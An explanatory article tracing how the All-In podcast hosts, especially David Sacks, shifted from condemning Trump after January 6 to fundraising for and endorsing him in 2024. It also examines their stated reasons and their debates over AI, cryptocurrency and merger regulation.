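# The All-In Podcast hosts' 2024 turn toward Donald Trump

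## The hosts and the candidates they considered before Trump, 2020 to May 2024

All-In is an American podcast about technology, business and politics. Four friends from the Silicon Valley investment world, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, started it in March 2020. In January 2021 Sacks and Palihapitiya condemned Donald Trump on the show for the attack on the US Capitol. In June 2024 they held a fundraiser for him at Sacks's house in San Francisco, and after the election Trump made Sacks his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The record up to May 2024 gives only modest support to the idea, which Sacks's later appointment might suggest, that AI policy drove the change of heart.

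The four hosts usually release an episode every week, often lasting 90 minutes or more. A Bloomberg Businessweek (2024) profile of Sacks, published the day before the fundraiser, put the show's Spotify following at about 420,000. That is modest for a political programme, but many of the listeners are founders and investors. The magazine also found that Republicans opposed to Trump avoided discussing Sacks in public, partly because they feared being criticised harshly on the show. Since 2022 the hosts have also run a yearly conference, the All-In Summit.

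All four hosts had money in industries that Washington regulates, though not in the same ones. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, then founded the workplace messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. Craft, the venture capital firm he started in 2017, has invested in three of Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX. Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive whose firm, Social Capital, backed the AI chip maker Groq and has held cryptocurrency. Calacanis, once a reporter on the internet industry, makes small early investments in start-ups, which have included Uber and Robinhood, a trading app that also sells cryptocurrency. Friedberg sold a farm-data company to Monsanto in 2013 and now runs The Production Board, a holding company for food, agriculture and life-science businesses.

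### After January 6

The hosts' harshest words about Trump come from the episode of January 8, 2021, two days after the Capitol riot. Mediaite's *Unearthed Video Shows All In Podcast Hosts Savaging Trump* quotes them at length. Sacks held Trump "clearly" responsible because he had spent two months repeating that the election was stolen, and said Trump had "disqualified himself from being a candidate at a national level." (Bloomberg Businessweek quotes the sentence as ending "at the national level again".) Sacks did not call for a trial. He argued that if the mob was a gun, Trump had loaded and pointed it, but had not specifically told anyone to storm the building. He thought a prosecution would be hard to win, and redundant because the public already saw Trump as culpable.

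Palihapitiya went further, calling Trump "a complete piece-of-shit fucking scumbag" and saying he wanted Trump to serve the combined jail time of everyone arrested in the riot. He also said Trump had insulted Black athletes who protested peacefully but spoken warmly of the rioters. According to Mediaite, Calacanis and Friedberg were also scathing.

Sacks's judgment left more room for a later change of position than Palihapitiya's. Palihapitiya had attacked Trump's character, while Sacks had made something closer to a forecast, that Trump was finished in national politics. That forecast could prove wrong without Sacks having to revise his opinion of Trump. When the large social networks banned Trump in 2021, the hosts devoted much of an episode to the bans. According to a machine-made summary on the website Summify, some of them worried that removing Trump from the platforms would shift attention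 from what he had done to the principle of free speech. They discussed an "internet court" and stricter regulation as ways to limit the companies' power.

### Sacks's money and Sacks's issue

Sacks had no settled party loyalty. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that he gave $50,000 to the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to the Democrat Hillary Clinton in 2016. He later said the Clinton donation was a favour for a friend who was holding a fundraiser. His wife, Jacqueline, gave $50,000 to Trump in 2016. Sacks sat out the 2020 presidential race. In the 2024 cycle he backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then running as a Democrat, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. He also co-hosted fundraisers for Kennedy and for the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur.

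Sacks's donations below the presidential level were more Republican. He gave almost $2 million to national candidates in 2022 and 2023, most of it to support JD Vance, the investor who won a Senate seat in Ohio. But he and his wife also gave to Senator Kyrsten Sinema, days after she resisted abolishing the 60-vote threshold for ending a Senate filibuster, and to Representative Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat who had objected when Twitter suppressed links to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. "I'm really more into the issues than candidates," Sacks told the magazine.

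He pressed hardest on Ukraine. In a speech in Washington five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Sacks (2022) called the moment the most dangerous in American foreign policy since the Cuban Missile Crisis, and mocked experts who said both that Russia threatened all of Europe and that its army was close to defeat. Two years later, Bloomberg Businessweek judged that perhaps his most prominent position was still that the United States should spend less on military aid to Ukraine and that Kyiv should make large concessions to end the war. The candidates he chose fit this position rather well, and had much more in common on Ukraine than on technology. Kennedy and Ramaswamy both wanted a negotiated settlement, and DeSantis had called the war a "territorial dispute" in March 2023, though he later qualified the phrase.

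### The interviews of 2023

All-In interviewed at least three presidential candidates in 2023, starting with Kennedy on May 5. The hosts spent roughly 97 minutes with him, according to the chapter time stamps published with the episode (All-In, 2023). Covid and vaccines took about 20 minutes, the news media 17, government spending and the debt 14, the war in Ukraine 13 and the intelligence agencies nearly 13. Nuclear power and the culture wars filled most of the rest. No chapter covers AI or the regulation of technology companies, although ChatGPT had been released five months earlier. The hosts may still have asked about these topics in passing.

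The hosts liked Kennedy's quarrel with institutions. The episode's chapter titles for the intelligence agencies and Covid both include "agency capture", the idea that regulators end up serving the industries they are supposed to police. KFF Health News' *Tech Luminaries Give RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Message a Boost* quotes Palihapitiya: "Tearing down all these institutions of power. It gives me glee." He said this nearly two hours into the episode, which places the remark in the hosts' discussion after the interview. The article argued that Kennedy's admirers in technology saw his views on vaccines as a side issue, though Covid and vaccines made up a fifth of the conversation.

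Video Highlight's *In conversation with Robert F. Kennedy Jr*, a machine-made summary, reports one participant's criticism that Kennedy tended to argue from correlation or circumstance without showing a cause. It also says the group compared Kennedy with Trump, favoured Kennedy, and discussed inviting both Trump and Joe Biden. The summary confuses the speakers' names too badly to attribute any of these remarks to a particular host with confidence. If its substance is right, the hosts were looking for an alternative to both front-runners in the spring of 2023. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Kennedy the following month.

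Between the interview and that fundraiser, on May 24, 2023, Sacks moderated the live audio conversation on Twitter in which DeSantis announced his Republican candidacy with Musk, who had bought the company the year before. Technical failures disrupted the opening and dominated the coverage. Sacks's support for a Democrat and a Republican within a few weeks makes more sense as a search for someone who could beat Biden, or at least push Sacks's issues into both primaries, than as an attempt to pick a president.

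Ramaswamy's interview took place some time after May 25, since the conversation touched on the 18-year prison sentence that the founder of the Oath Keepers militia received that day. Summify's *In conversation with Vivek Ramaswamy* doesn't mention a question about AI. Technology came up through foreign policy and energy. Ramaswamy said he would defend Taiwan at least until the United States could make its own advanced semiconductors, which he compared to oil in strategic importance, and he wanted to shut down the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He described Trump as a successful president whose presence set off a "psychiatric illness" in 30 percent of the country, which may have appealed to listeners who liked Trump's policies more than the man. Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Ramaswamy that year at $50,000 a plate.

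Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, followed in All-In's *E145* (2023), whose listed release date is September 8. He was running as the Republican field's most direct critic of Trump and had visited Kyiv a month earlier to show support for Ukraine. His criticism of Trump matched Sacks's position in January 2021, but the two held opposite views on Ukraine. Bloomberg Businessweek's list of candidates Sacks backed does not include Christie. This is only one case, but it suggests that by late 2023 Sacks gave more weight to a candidate's view of the war than to the candidate's view of January 6.

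### What technology investors held against Biden

Bloomberg Businessweek reported that by June 2024 many people in technology blamed Biden for inflation and criticised his administration's approach to AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust.

Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, was the newest of them and probably the lightest. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests in which staff try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations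 a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models from a handful of rich companies, and a start-up that built its product on somebody else's model had nothing to report. The order also did not require a licence or permission to release anything. Critics objected that the threshold measured computing power rather than danger, that the Commerce Department could change it, and that a reporting duty might be the first step toward a licensing system. The hosts made most of their own arguments about AI rules after June 2024.

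Under Gary Gensler, the Securities and Exchange Commission held that most digital tokens were securities. It relied on a 1946 Supreme Court test, which asks whether people are investing money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. If a token meets the test, its issuer must register it and disclose its finances, and any exchange that lists it must also register. In June 2023 the commission sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States, on successive days. Cryptocurrency firms complained that the agency made policy through lawsuits, and in December 2023 it refused Coinbase's request to write rules for digital assets. Gensler answered that the law was already clear and the firms were ignoring it. He could also point to FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money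 missing. The courts had not settled the matter by May 2024. One federal judge had ruled that a token was a security when sold to institutions but not when sold on exchanges, while another had let most of the case against Coinbase proceed.

Merger review affected the hosts' business most directly. A venture fund makes its money when a start-up it has backed goes public or a larger company buys it, and Sacks, Calacanis and Friedberg had each sold a company to a bigger one. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, under Lina Khan, and the Justice Department issued stricter merger guidelines. The agencies measure market concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. They had previously presumed harm when a merger raised the index by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500, but the new guidelines lowered those thresholds to 100 and 1,800. A merger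 of firms with 6 and 9 percent of a market adds 108 points, enough to trigger the presumption if the resulting index is above 1,800.

Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and the commission had failed in court to stop Meta from buying a virtual-reality start-up and Microsoft from buying the games company Activision. Even so, a long investigation can kill a deal, and the prospect of one can put off a buyer. Supporters of both parties made this complaint. According to Summify's summary of an August 2024 All-In episode, Palihapitiya and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a leading Democratic donor, agreed that Khan's strictness was discouraging venture investment by closing off acquisitions. They also gave her credit for acting against price cartels. Hoffman still supported the Democrats that year, so the grievance was not enough by itself to move an investor to Trump.

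Of the hosts, Friedberg came closest to citing regulation as a reason for the industry's new interest in elections. He told Bloomberg Businessweek by email that it was "only natural" for people in Silicon Valley to engage more in national politics as federal officials took more interest in their business, though he said he was speaking generally. In the same profile, Sacks complained about Biden's performance over four years but did not single out AI.

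By then Christie, Ramaswamy and DeSantis had left the race, all in January 2024, and Kennedy, who had quit the Democratic primary to run as an independent, had little prospect of winning. Palihapitiya said that All-In had invited Biden on the show and had not heard back, but he did not say when the invitation was made. Trump accepted his invitation, and his conversation with the hosts appeared two weeks after the fundraiser.

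## June 2024: the fundraiser, the endorsement and the Trump interview

Trump came to Sacks's house in San Francisco on Thursday, June 6, 2024. A week earlier, a New York jury had found him guilty of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records in a case about hush money for the porn actress Stormy Daniels. Sacks had sided with Trump well before the verdict. In March, hours after Trump secured the Republican nomination, Sacks met Senator Vance and Donald Trump Jr. at a Washington hotel and indicated that he would back Trump, according to a New York Times report that Fox News confirmed. By then, the candidates Sacks had preferred had dropped out or had little chance. The timing makes his support look more like a choice among the remaining candidates than a response to anything that happened that spring.

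### The fundraiser

Sacks and his wife hosted the event with Palihapitiya. It was probably a bigger step for Palihapitiya, who had given Biden more than $250,000 in 2020, according to campaign records cited in NBC Connecticut's *Trump heads to tech fundraiser in San Francisco*. A ticket to the reception cost $50,000. Dinner cost $300,000 for one person or $500,000 for a couple, according to 48 Hills, a local news site hostile to the event. American law let an individual give a candidate only $3,300 per election that year, so donors at events like this usually write cheques to a joint committee, which divides the money between the campaign and party committees.

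Sacks told the Fox Business presenter Larry Kudlow the next day that the hosts had hoped for $5 million and raised $12 million, according to The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump*. About 100 people attended, so the average was $120,000 each. At the listed prices, roughly two thirds of them must have come only for the reception.

The sum was large for one evening but small next to the $141 million that Trump's campaign and the Republican National Committee said they had raised in May, including nearly $53 million in the 24 hours after the verdict. The location was harder to replace than the money. Trump had not visited San Francisco for at least a decade, and the fundraiser let him show that well-known investors in a Democratic city would host him a week after his conviction.

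Sacks had thought about the event in much the same way. On the podcast the week before, he said that many people supported Trump but didn't want to admit it, and that the fundraiser might set off a "preference cascade". The idea goes back to the economist Timur Kuran, who studied people who hide political opinions they think are unpopular. Each person who speaks up makes it a little safer for the next, so public opinion can shift quickly even if few people have changed their minds in private. If Sacks was right, the guests' public support for Trump mattered more than the money raised.

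One guest's account partly supports this theory. Ryan Selkis, who ran the cryptocurrency research company Messari, had never voted for Trump. He told Heath, in *Silicon Valley warms up to Donald Trump*, that he had worried about his safety on the way to the house and then found a street crowd that favoured Trump by ten to one. But Selkis had already attended a fundraiser at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, so the San Francisco event can't have been what led him to support Trump openly.

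Selkis also said the cryptocurrency business was well represented. The Los Angeles Times (2024) listed the Winklevoss twins, who founded the exchange Gemini, along with Coinbase executives and "some AI leaders", whom it did not identify. Three people present told Reuters that Trump said he would be the "crypto president" and attacked Democratic attempts to regulate the industry (*Trump pitches himself as 'crypto president' at San Francisco tech fundraiser*, 2024). As Selkis remembered it, Trump's general message was that Biden had let red tape get out of control and that anyone who wanted innovation to flourish should vote for Trump.

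The only exchange about AI in Selkis's account was really about cryptocurrency too. To counter deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio made with AI, a guest proposed authenticating genuine recordings with digital signatures on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that underlies bitcoin. Trump liked the idea and joked that it was better than what he had heard from Elon Musk. Such a signature can show who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the scene in it really happened, and it doesn't strictly need a blockchain. Selkis had an interest in remembering this part of the evening. Trump later said he had learned something else about AI at the house.

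Sacks told the television presenter Laura Ingraham the next day that the guests' support was "not that transactional" and that most of them simply wanted the country to do better. By contrast, The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), a hostile profile, attributes much of the $12 million to cryptocurrency moguls and argues that Sacks's positions always benefit him. Its examples include his demand in 2023 that the government rescue start-ups' uninsured deposits when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, although he called himself a libertarian.

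The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an exchange owner facing a lawsuit from the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't need a private bargain with Trump, who was publicly promising to change the policy. Self-interest explains Sacks's choice less well. He had campaigned hardest for cutting military aid to Ukraine, but Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the defence start-up Anduril, which if anything gave him a financial reason to oppose such cuts.

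### Sacks's endorsement

A couple of hours before the guests arrived, Sacks published a statement on X titled "Why I'm Backing President Trump". He wrote that he gave money to many candidates but endorsed few, and that he was backing Trump because Biden had gone wrong on four issues: economic policy, foreign policy, border policy and "legal fairness", by which Sacks meant the prosecutions of Trump. He did not list AI, cryptocurrency or any other kind of technology regulation. A shorter list he had posted on June 2 similarly blamed Biden for a slowing economy, inflation, "a world on fire" and partisan prosecutions.

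Sacks wrote that voters had lived through four years of each man, adding, "In tech, we call this an A/B test." In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users at the same time. Because the groups are random, any large difference in how they behave probably comes from the product. Trump and Biden, however, governed one after the other, and a pandemic began in Trump's last year and disrupted prices and supply well into Biden's term. A voter who ends Trump's record in 2019 will judge the economy very differently from one who includes 2020. Comparing their records may still be a sensible way to choose between two men who have both been president, but it lacks the random assignment that protects an A/B test against coincidence.

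About two weeks later, the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman disputed Sacks's conclusion, writing that he "is reading the results backwards", and accused him of repeating pro-Putin propaganda, Business Insider reported. Sacks did not answer at length.

The endorsement also did not fully explain why Sacks's position had changed since 2021. Trump's term had less than two weeks left when Sacks declared him disqualified after January 6, so Sacks already knew almost all of the record he was now praising. The difference in 2024 was that Biden also had a record, and Sacks argued that it was worse. That is a reason to prefer Trump, but the four criteria gave Sacks no obvious place to weigh the attack on the Capitol.

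A day later, Ingraham asked Sacks on television what Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley hoped to gain. *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support* (Lopez, 2024) quotes him as saying that Biden had been "extremely hostile toward the crypto industry" and was "already trying to overregulate AI". The complaint about cryptocurrency concerned things the government had done, such as suing exchanges, but the one about AI was more of a warning, since Biden's AI order had so far required reports from a few large developers. Sacks was also describing what the industry cared about, and he had left AI out when he wrote down his own reasons for supporting Trump.

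Palihapitiya gave AI more weight. In the All-In episode of June 14, he called Trump "pro-innovation" and said that Trump supported both AI and cryptocurrency. Calacanis, who had not endorsed anyone, credited Trump with being willing to reverse his positions to win votes. Trump had done so on cryptocurrency, having said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam. A politician who can be won over is attractive to an industry that wants something from him, but other groups can win him over too, as Trump showed the hosts the following week.

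### The interview of June 20

The hosts recorded their conversation with Trump on Wednesday, June 19, and released it the next day. Sacks began with business, complaining about the lack of clear rules for cryptocurrency, the shortage of technology mergers and the difficulty of getting credit. Trump replied by talking about regulation in general and about taxes.

The hosts should have asked Trump a second question about mergers. He was not an obvious ally on the subject, because his first administration had brought the first of the recent federal cases against Google and Facebook, as Tim Wu, a former Biden adviser, pointed out to The Atlantic. An investor hoping to sell start-ups to large technology companies had good reason to ask whether Trump would do the same again.

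Trump brought up AI himself, in an answer about government spending. He said it would require two or three times as much electricity as the country had, and traced the idea to conversations at the fundraiser at Sacks's house. His figure was far above forecasts published that spring, which had data centres of every kind using less than a tenth of American electricity by 2030. The remark also had little to do with Sacks's complaint on television about Biden's reporting rules, since repealing them would not have produced new power plants or transmission lines.

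On foreign policy, Trump came close to Sacks's view when he said he thought the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO was the real reason the war had started. Sacks had argued for two years that the alliance's expansion provoked Russia. Critics of that theory point to Vladimir Putin's repeated claim that Ukraine is historically part of Russia, which would give him a motive regardless of what NATO did. Trump's answer, on the issue where Sacks had been most outspoken, was far more specific than anything he said about AI.

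### The green-card promise

The answer that made news was about immigration. Three of the four hosts are immigrants, but it was Calacanis, who is not, who asked Trump to promise "us" more ability to bring the best and brightest people in the world to America. Trump promised, and said that anyone who graduated from an American college, including a two-year junior college, should automatically receive a green card, which grants permanent residence. Sacks then asked whether he would expand the H-1B programme of temporary visas, which technology companies rely on for skilled foreign workers, once he had fixed the border. Trump said yes, according to *Trump proposes giving green cards to all noncitizen college graduates* (Ibssa and Kim, 2024).

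For a start-up, the existing system is slow and uncertain. A foreign graduate can usually work for one year on a student visa, or three with a degree in science or engineering. After that, most need an H-1B visa, and companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 new ones a year. A green card through an employer takes longer still. Congress limits these to about 140,000 a year, including those for spouses and children, and citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of them, so Indian engineers can wait for decades. A green card granted at graduation would have removed all these steps.

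The proposal would also have been an enormous change. About a million foreign students were in the country in the 2021–22 academic year, and the government granted about a million green cards of all kinds in the year ending September 2022, according to *Trump Says He Would Give Green Cards to All Foreign College Students* (Cameron, 2024). Only some of those students graduate each year, so the number of new cards would not have doubled. ABC News' *Trump proposes green cards for foreign grads of US colleges* referred to potentially hundreds of thousands of graduates. Trump vowed to deal with the problem on his first day in office, but a president can't lift limits that Congress has set by law.

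The promise also contradicted much of what Trump had done before. He told the hosts that he had wanted such a policy in his first term but that Covid had prevented it. Yet in 2017, nearly three years before the pandemic, he ordered his cabinet to suggest ways of reserving business visas for the best-paid or most skilled applicants, and he later backed a plan to halve legal immigration. He had called the H-1B programme a "theft of American prosperity". During the pandemic his government tightened the restrictions further and proposed deporting foreign students who attended no classes in person.

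The campaign began to qualify the promise within hours of the episode's release. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said an "aggressive vetting process" would exclude communists, radical Islamists, supporters of Hamas, "America haters" and people likely to depend on public benefits. Only the most skilled graduates would then be eligible. In a statement to ABC News on Friday, Leavitt added that these graduates would never undercut American wages or workers.

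The vetting was the smaller change, since green card applicants already go through background checks. Leavitt's version also dropped the word "automatically", which had made the offer so striking, and a programme for the most skilled would be unlikely to include every junior college graduate. The revised offer was close to the preference for highly skilled immigrants that Trump had sometimes expressed as president. Biden's campaign called the original offer an "empty promise". A year later, Fortune (2025) recalled the offer in an article that quoted a foreigner who took Trump's policies to mean "Leave".

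### The debrief and the case against the interviewers

After Trump left, the hosts discussed the interview. Calacanis was still undecided and regretted that nobody had asked about January 6. Friedberg remained unconvinced on spending and tariffs. He had reason to be, as the federal debt had grown from about $20 trillion to almost $28 trillion during Trump's first term, and importers tend to pass at least part of a tariff on to their customers. His doubts concerned economic policy, the first item in Sacks's endorsement, on which Sacks thought Trump had plainly done better.

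Two of the four interviewers, Sacks and Palihapitiya, had raised $12 million for Trump less than two weeks before, and one of them had formally endorsed him. Most newspapers would not let a reporter in that position conduct the interview. But the two had been open about their support, so regular listeners would have known about it, and Palihapitiya said All-In had also invited Biden. A relaxed conversation can also draw out things that a hostile one does not. Trump might well have answered the green card question more carefully if a reporter he distrusted had asked it.

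But openness about a conflict of interest does not make up for the questions the hosts didn't ask. Sacks and Palihapitiya had condemned Trump over January 6 in episodes of the same podcast that listeners could still look up, and they could have asked him about it or explained to him why it no longer decided the matter. Calacanis had not hosted the fundraiser and did not ask either, so the money can't be the whole explanation. Courtesy toward a famous guest may have mattered as much. Calacanis's question about immigration had the same weakness. He asked Trump to promise "us" something, and someone who has just been granted a request is unlikely to bring up the other person's record.

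Fortune reported that Sacks, by then a government adviser, said at a White House AI event in July 2025 that he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on the podcast.

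## July to November 2024: the convention speech, Vance and the argument over AI rules

Sacks addressed the Republican convention in Milwaukee on July 15, 2024, two days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. He spoke in prime time for about six and a half minutes and did not mention AI or the regulation of technology companies.

The omission is odder given the evening's theme. PBS News' *2024 Republican National Convention RNC Night 1* (2024) explains that the party had set aside the first night for the economy, under the slogan "Make America Wealthy Again". That theme was well suited to an entrepreneur who thought federal rules were holding back his industry.

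### The speech and its reception

Sacks first blamed Democratic government for the crime, homeless encampments and open drug use in San Francisco, then accused Biden of losing control of the border. Most of the speech was about foreign wars. He argued that Trump had handed over a fairly peaceful world and that Biden had wrecked it. He said that Biden "provoked, yes, provoked, the Russians to invade Ukraine" with talk of NATO expansion, and had then rejected every chance of peace, including a deal two months into the war. He called Biden's policy on Israel and Hamas incoherent and warned that the world was close to a third world war.

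Much of this was condensed from a talk that Sacks gave in Washington in March, when Vance introduced him. The talk lasted more than 40 minutes, and according to UnHerd (2024), Sacks blamed Biden for prolonging, escalating and "partly" provoking the war. He said American policy had backfired in four ways: sanctions had hurt Europe more than Russia, whose economy outgrew those of the G7 countries in 2023; military aid had drained Western stocks of weapons; diplomacy had pushed other countries away from the dollar; and the war was emptying Ukraine of working-age people. At the convention, he repeated the accusation against Biden but left out most of the supporting argument.

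Both parts of the accusation can be disputed. National Review's *A Night for Progressive Republicanism* (2024) answered that Ukrainian membership of NATO had not been a serious prospect since 2008, and that Biden, like other leaders, had spoken of it only as an aspiration. Sacks could reply that Biden's government refused Russia's demand in late 2021 to rule out membership, but that was far from a plan to admit Ukraine, and Russia still chose to invade. The peace deal was less complete than Sacks implied. The drafts of spring 2022 would have made Ukraine neutral, but the two sides had not agreed on how large an army it could keep, and Russia wanted a veto over whether other countries could come to Ukraine's defence.

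The audience gave Sacks a cool reception. He paused several times for applause that did not come, according to Mediaite's *Pro-Trump Entrepreneur David Sacks Brutally Roasted for ‘Bombing’ in RNC Speech* (2024), which collected online mockery of the speech. He got his loudest response when he named Trump and Vance. A joke that pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian protesters agreed only on an obscene chant about Biden also drew some applause. Sacks later maintained on All-In that the audience had applauded him, according to Recall's *Trump assassination attempt, Secret Service failure, Inside the RNC, VC liquidity problem*, a machine-made summary of the episode. They did applaud at times, but not for the passage on Ukraine, which he most wanted to be well received.

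Conservatives who supported Ukraine were angrier than the delegates. In a second National Review article, the writer recalled that Jeane Kirkpatrick, Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, had told the 1984 Republican convention that her fellow Democrats always blamed America first. The writer thought she could now give much the same speech about Republicans. Sacks was delighted with the reaction. The next day he wrote on X that it had been a rough day for "neocons and Ukraine stans" ("stan" is slang for an obsessive fan) and finished with "Cope and seethe, grifters."

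Sacks did not mention AI in his convention speech. By itself, the omission would mean little, because the organisers limited his word count and a party convention is poorly suited to technical subjects such as computing thresholds. It means more alongside his June endorsement of Trump, which had no such limit and also left AI out. Both the endorsement and the speech, made within six weeks of each other, included the war in Ukraine in the case for Trump.

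### Vance

Trump had announced Vance as his running mate that afternoon. According to press accounts, he had asked the guests at the June dinner at Sacks's house whom he should choose, and Sacks and Palihapitiya both backed Vance. It is not known how much their support influenced Trump. Donald Trump Jr. and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had known Trump far longer, also pushed hard for Vance.

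The two hosts had clear reasons to like Vance. He had worked in venture capital, including at a firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, who later spent $15 million on his Senate race. Sacks had been another large donor, and Vance agreed with him on Ukraine. On technology, Vance was a less obvious choice. In February 2024 he had praised Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as one of the few Biden officials doing a good job, although her merger policy was among the industry's main complaints. Start-up investors could accept his support for Khan if they cared more about curbing Google than about selling companies to it. Fortune noted that Vance's hostility to the largest companies had pleased some people in the start-up world.

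Vance's view of AI rules followed from that hostility. At a Senate hearing a few days before his selection, he said that the heads of big technology companies often came to Congress to warn of AI's dangers and ask for regulation, and he worried that the resulting rules would protect those companies from competitors. The worry is reasonable. A large company can afford lawyers and safety auditors more easily than a small one, so a costly rule can help the firms it is supposed to restrain. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to the largest developers.

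Vance joined the hosts at the All-In Summit in September. Calacanis had regretted in June that nobody asked Trump about January 6. This time the subject came up, and Vance's answer made headlines. He said that in Mike Pence's place he would have asked the states to submit alternative slates of electors and let the country debate them. Pence had refused to interfere with the count. Sacks had said in 2021 that Trump's claims about the election made him responsible for the riot, but he was now campaigning for a candidate who defended the plan those claims had supported.

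### What the hosts thought about AI rules

By then the hosts had argued about AI regulation for more than a year, and Palihapitiya had at first supported it. In mid-April 2023 they discussed AutoGPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 work through a task with little human help by writing its own next instructions. Palihapitiya thought that software like this could do serious harm in the wrong hands and wanted a federal agency to vet powerful systems before release. He pointed out that new drugs already have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration and new aircraft the Federal Aviation Administration, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

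Sacks thought this was far too early. Drug regulators have decades of experience in running trials to test whether a medicine is safe and whether it works. Nobody had comparable tests for a general-purpose AI model, so an agency would have to make up its standards as it went along. Sacks also thought American software had succeeded because programmers had never needed the government's permission to publish it. Friedberg doubted that an approval system could work, since anyone could copy open-source code and run it in another country.

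The drug analogy is weaker than Palihapitiya made it sound, but Sacks's objection doesn't fully refute it. The lack of good tests is a reason not to make companies pass one, but also a reason for a government to find out what they are building, which it can do by requiring reports. Friedberg's point was strong against rules for small programs such as AutoGPT and much weaker against rules for the models underneath them. Anyone could copy AutoGPT, but GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's own servers, and only a few companies could afford to train a rival.

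In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. The title of the hosts' next discussion of the subject described Altman as playing chess with regulators. Sacks suspected that OpenAI wanted a licensing system because it was already ahead and would help to write the rules. Vance made the same argument to the Senate a year later.

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and the hosts discussed it within days. Friedberg complained that it regulated methods when it should have regulated outcomes. Like other critics of the order's computing threshold, he thought the computing power used to train a model was a poor guide to its danger. Defenders of the threshold accept that it is a crude measure, but reply that computing power is one of the few things a government can check before anyone has used the model, and that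 a rule about outcomes takes effect only after harm has occurred.

In the spring of 2023, Palihapitiya had called for much stricter AI regulation than Biden ever imposed. Biden's order asked developers only for reports. By June 2024, Palihapitiya was praising Trump as the "pro-innovation" candidate. He could reasonably have changed his mind about a fast-moving technology in those 14 months, but his earlier proposal makes it harder to attribute his choice to a fear of heavy regulation.

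California came closer to what the critics feared when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. Opponents said the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with a model after its release, so companies would stop publishing open models. Supporters answered that the bill required little more than the large companies had already promised to do.

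The fight over SB 1047 did not follow party lines. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July and become his most important donor in the technology industry, said California should probably pass it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Representative Ro Khanna, both Democrats, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, which was close to Friedberg's criticism of Biden's order.

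### The Republican platform and the charge against Biden's order

On the day Sacks spoke in Milwaukee, the delegates adopted a platform promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. They called the order "dangerous", said it "hinders AI Innovation" and accused it of forcing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they offered only "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", and did not say what, if anything, companies would have to report. This official position suited the industry, and Sacks could have cited it in his speech but did not.

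There was little sign that the order had hindered innovation. By outside estimates, no model released before the election had passed the threshold for reporting. The Commerce Department did not propose permanent reporting rules until September 2024, and it estimated that they would cover no more than 15 companies. Private investment in American AI companies rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This doesn't prove that the order did no damage, since investment might have risen even faster without it, but if the order had been stifling the industry, there should have been some evidence of it.

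The claim about left-wing ideas had more basis. Biden had also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as housing, hiring and benefits, and conservatives expected officials to use these instructions to shape chatbots' answers. But the instructions were addressed to the agencies and gave chatbot developers no new duties. The better argument for repeal was that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from software companies without a vote in Congress, and a later president could use the same law to demand much more.

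### Andreessen and Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, endorsed Trump the day after Sacks's speech. Unlike Sacks, they explicitly named AI. Fortune reported that they gave taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their three main reasons in a 90-minute podcast. Their firm had invested heavily in cryptocurrency and backed many AI start-ups, and Horowitz said openly that the future of their business was at stake, along with the future of the country.

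They argued that Biden's order would give control of AI to a few giant companies. "They're going to enshrine basically an OPEC of AI," Andreessen said, comparing the companies to the cartel of oil exporters. Such a cartel needs a way to keep competitors out, and a duty to file reports does not do that. If anything, the burden fell on the giants and spared the small firms that Andreessen and Horowitz call "Little Tech". Their argument works only if reporting leads to licensing. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, so the fear had some basis, but Biden had not proposed it.

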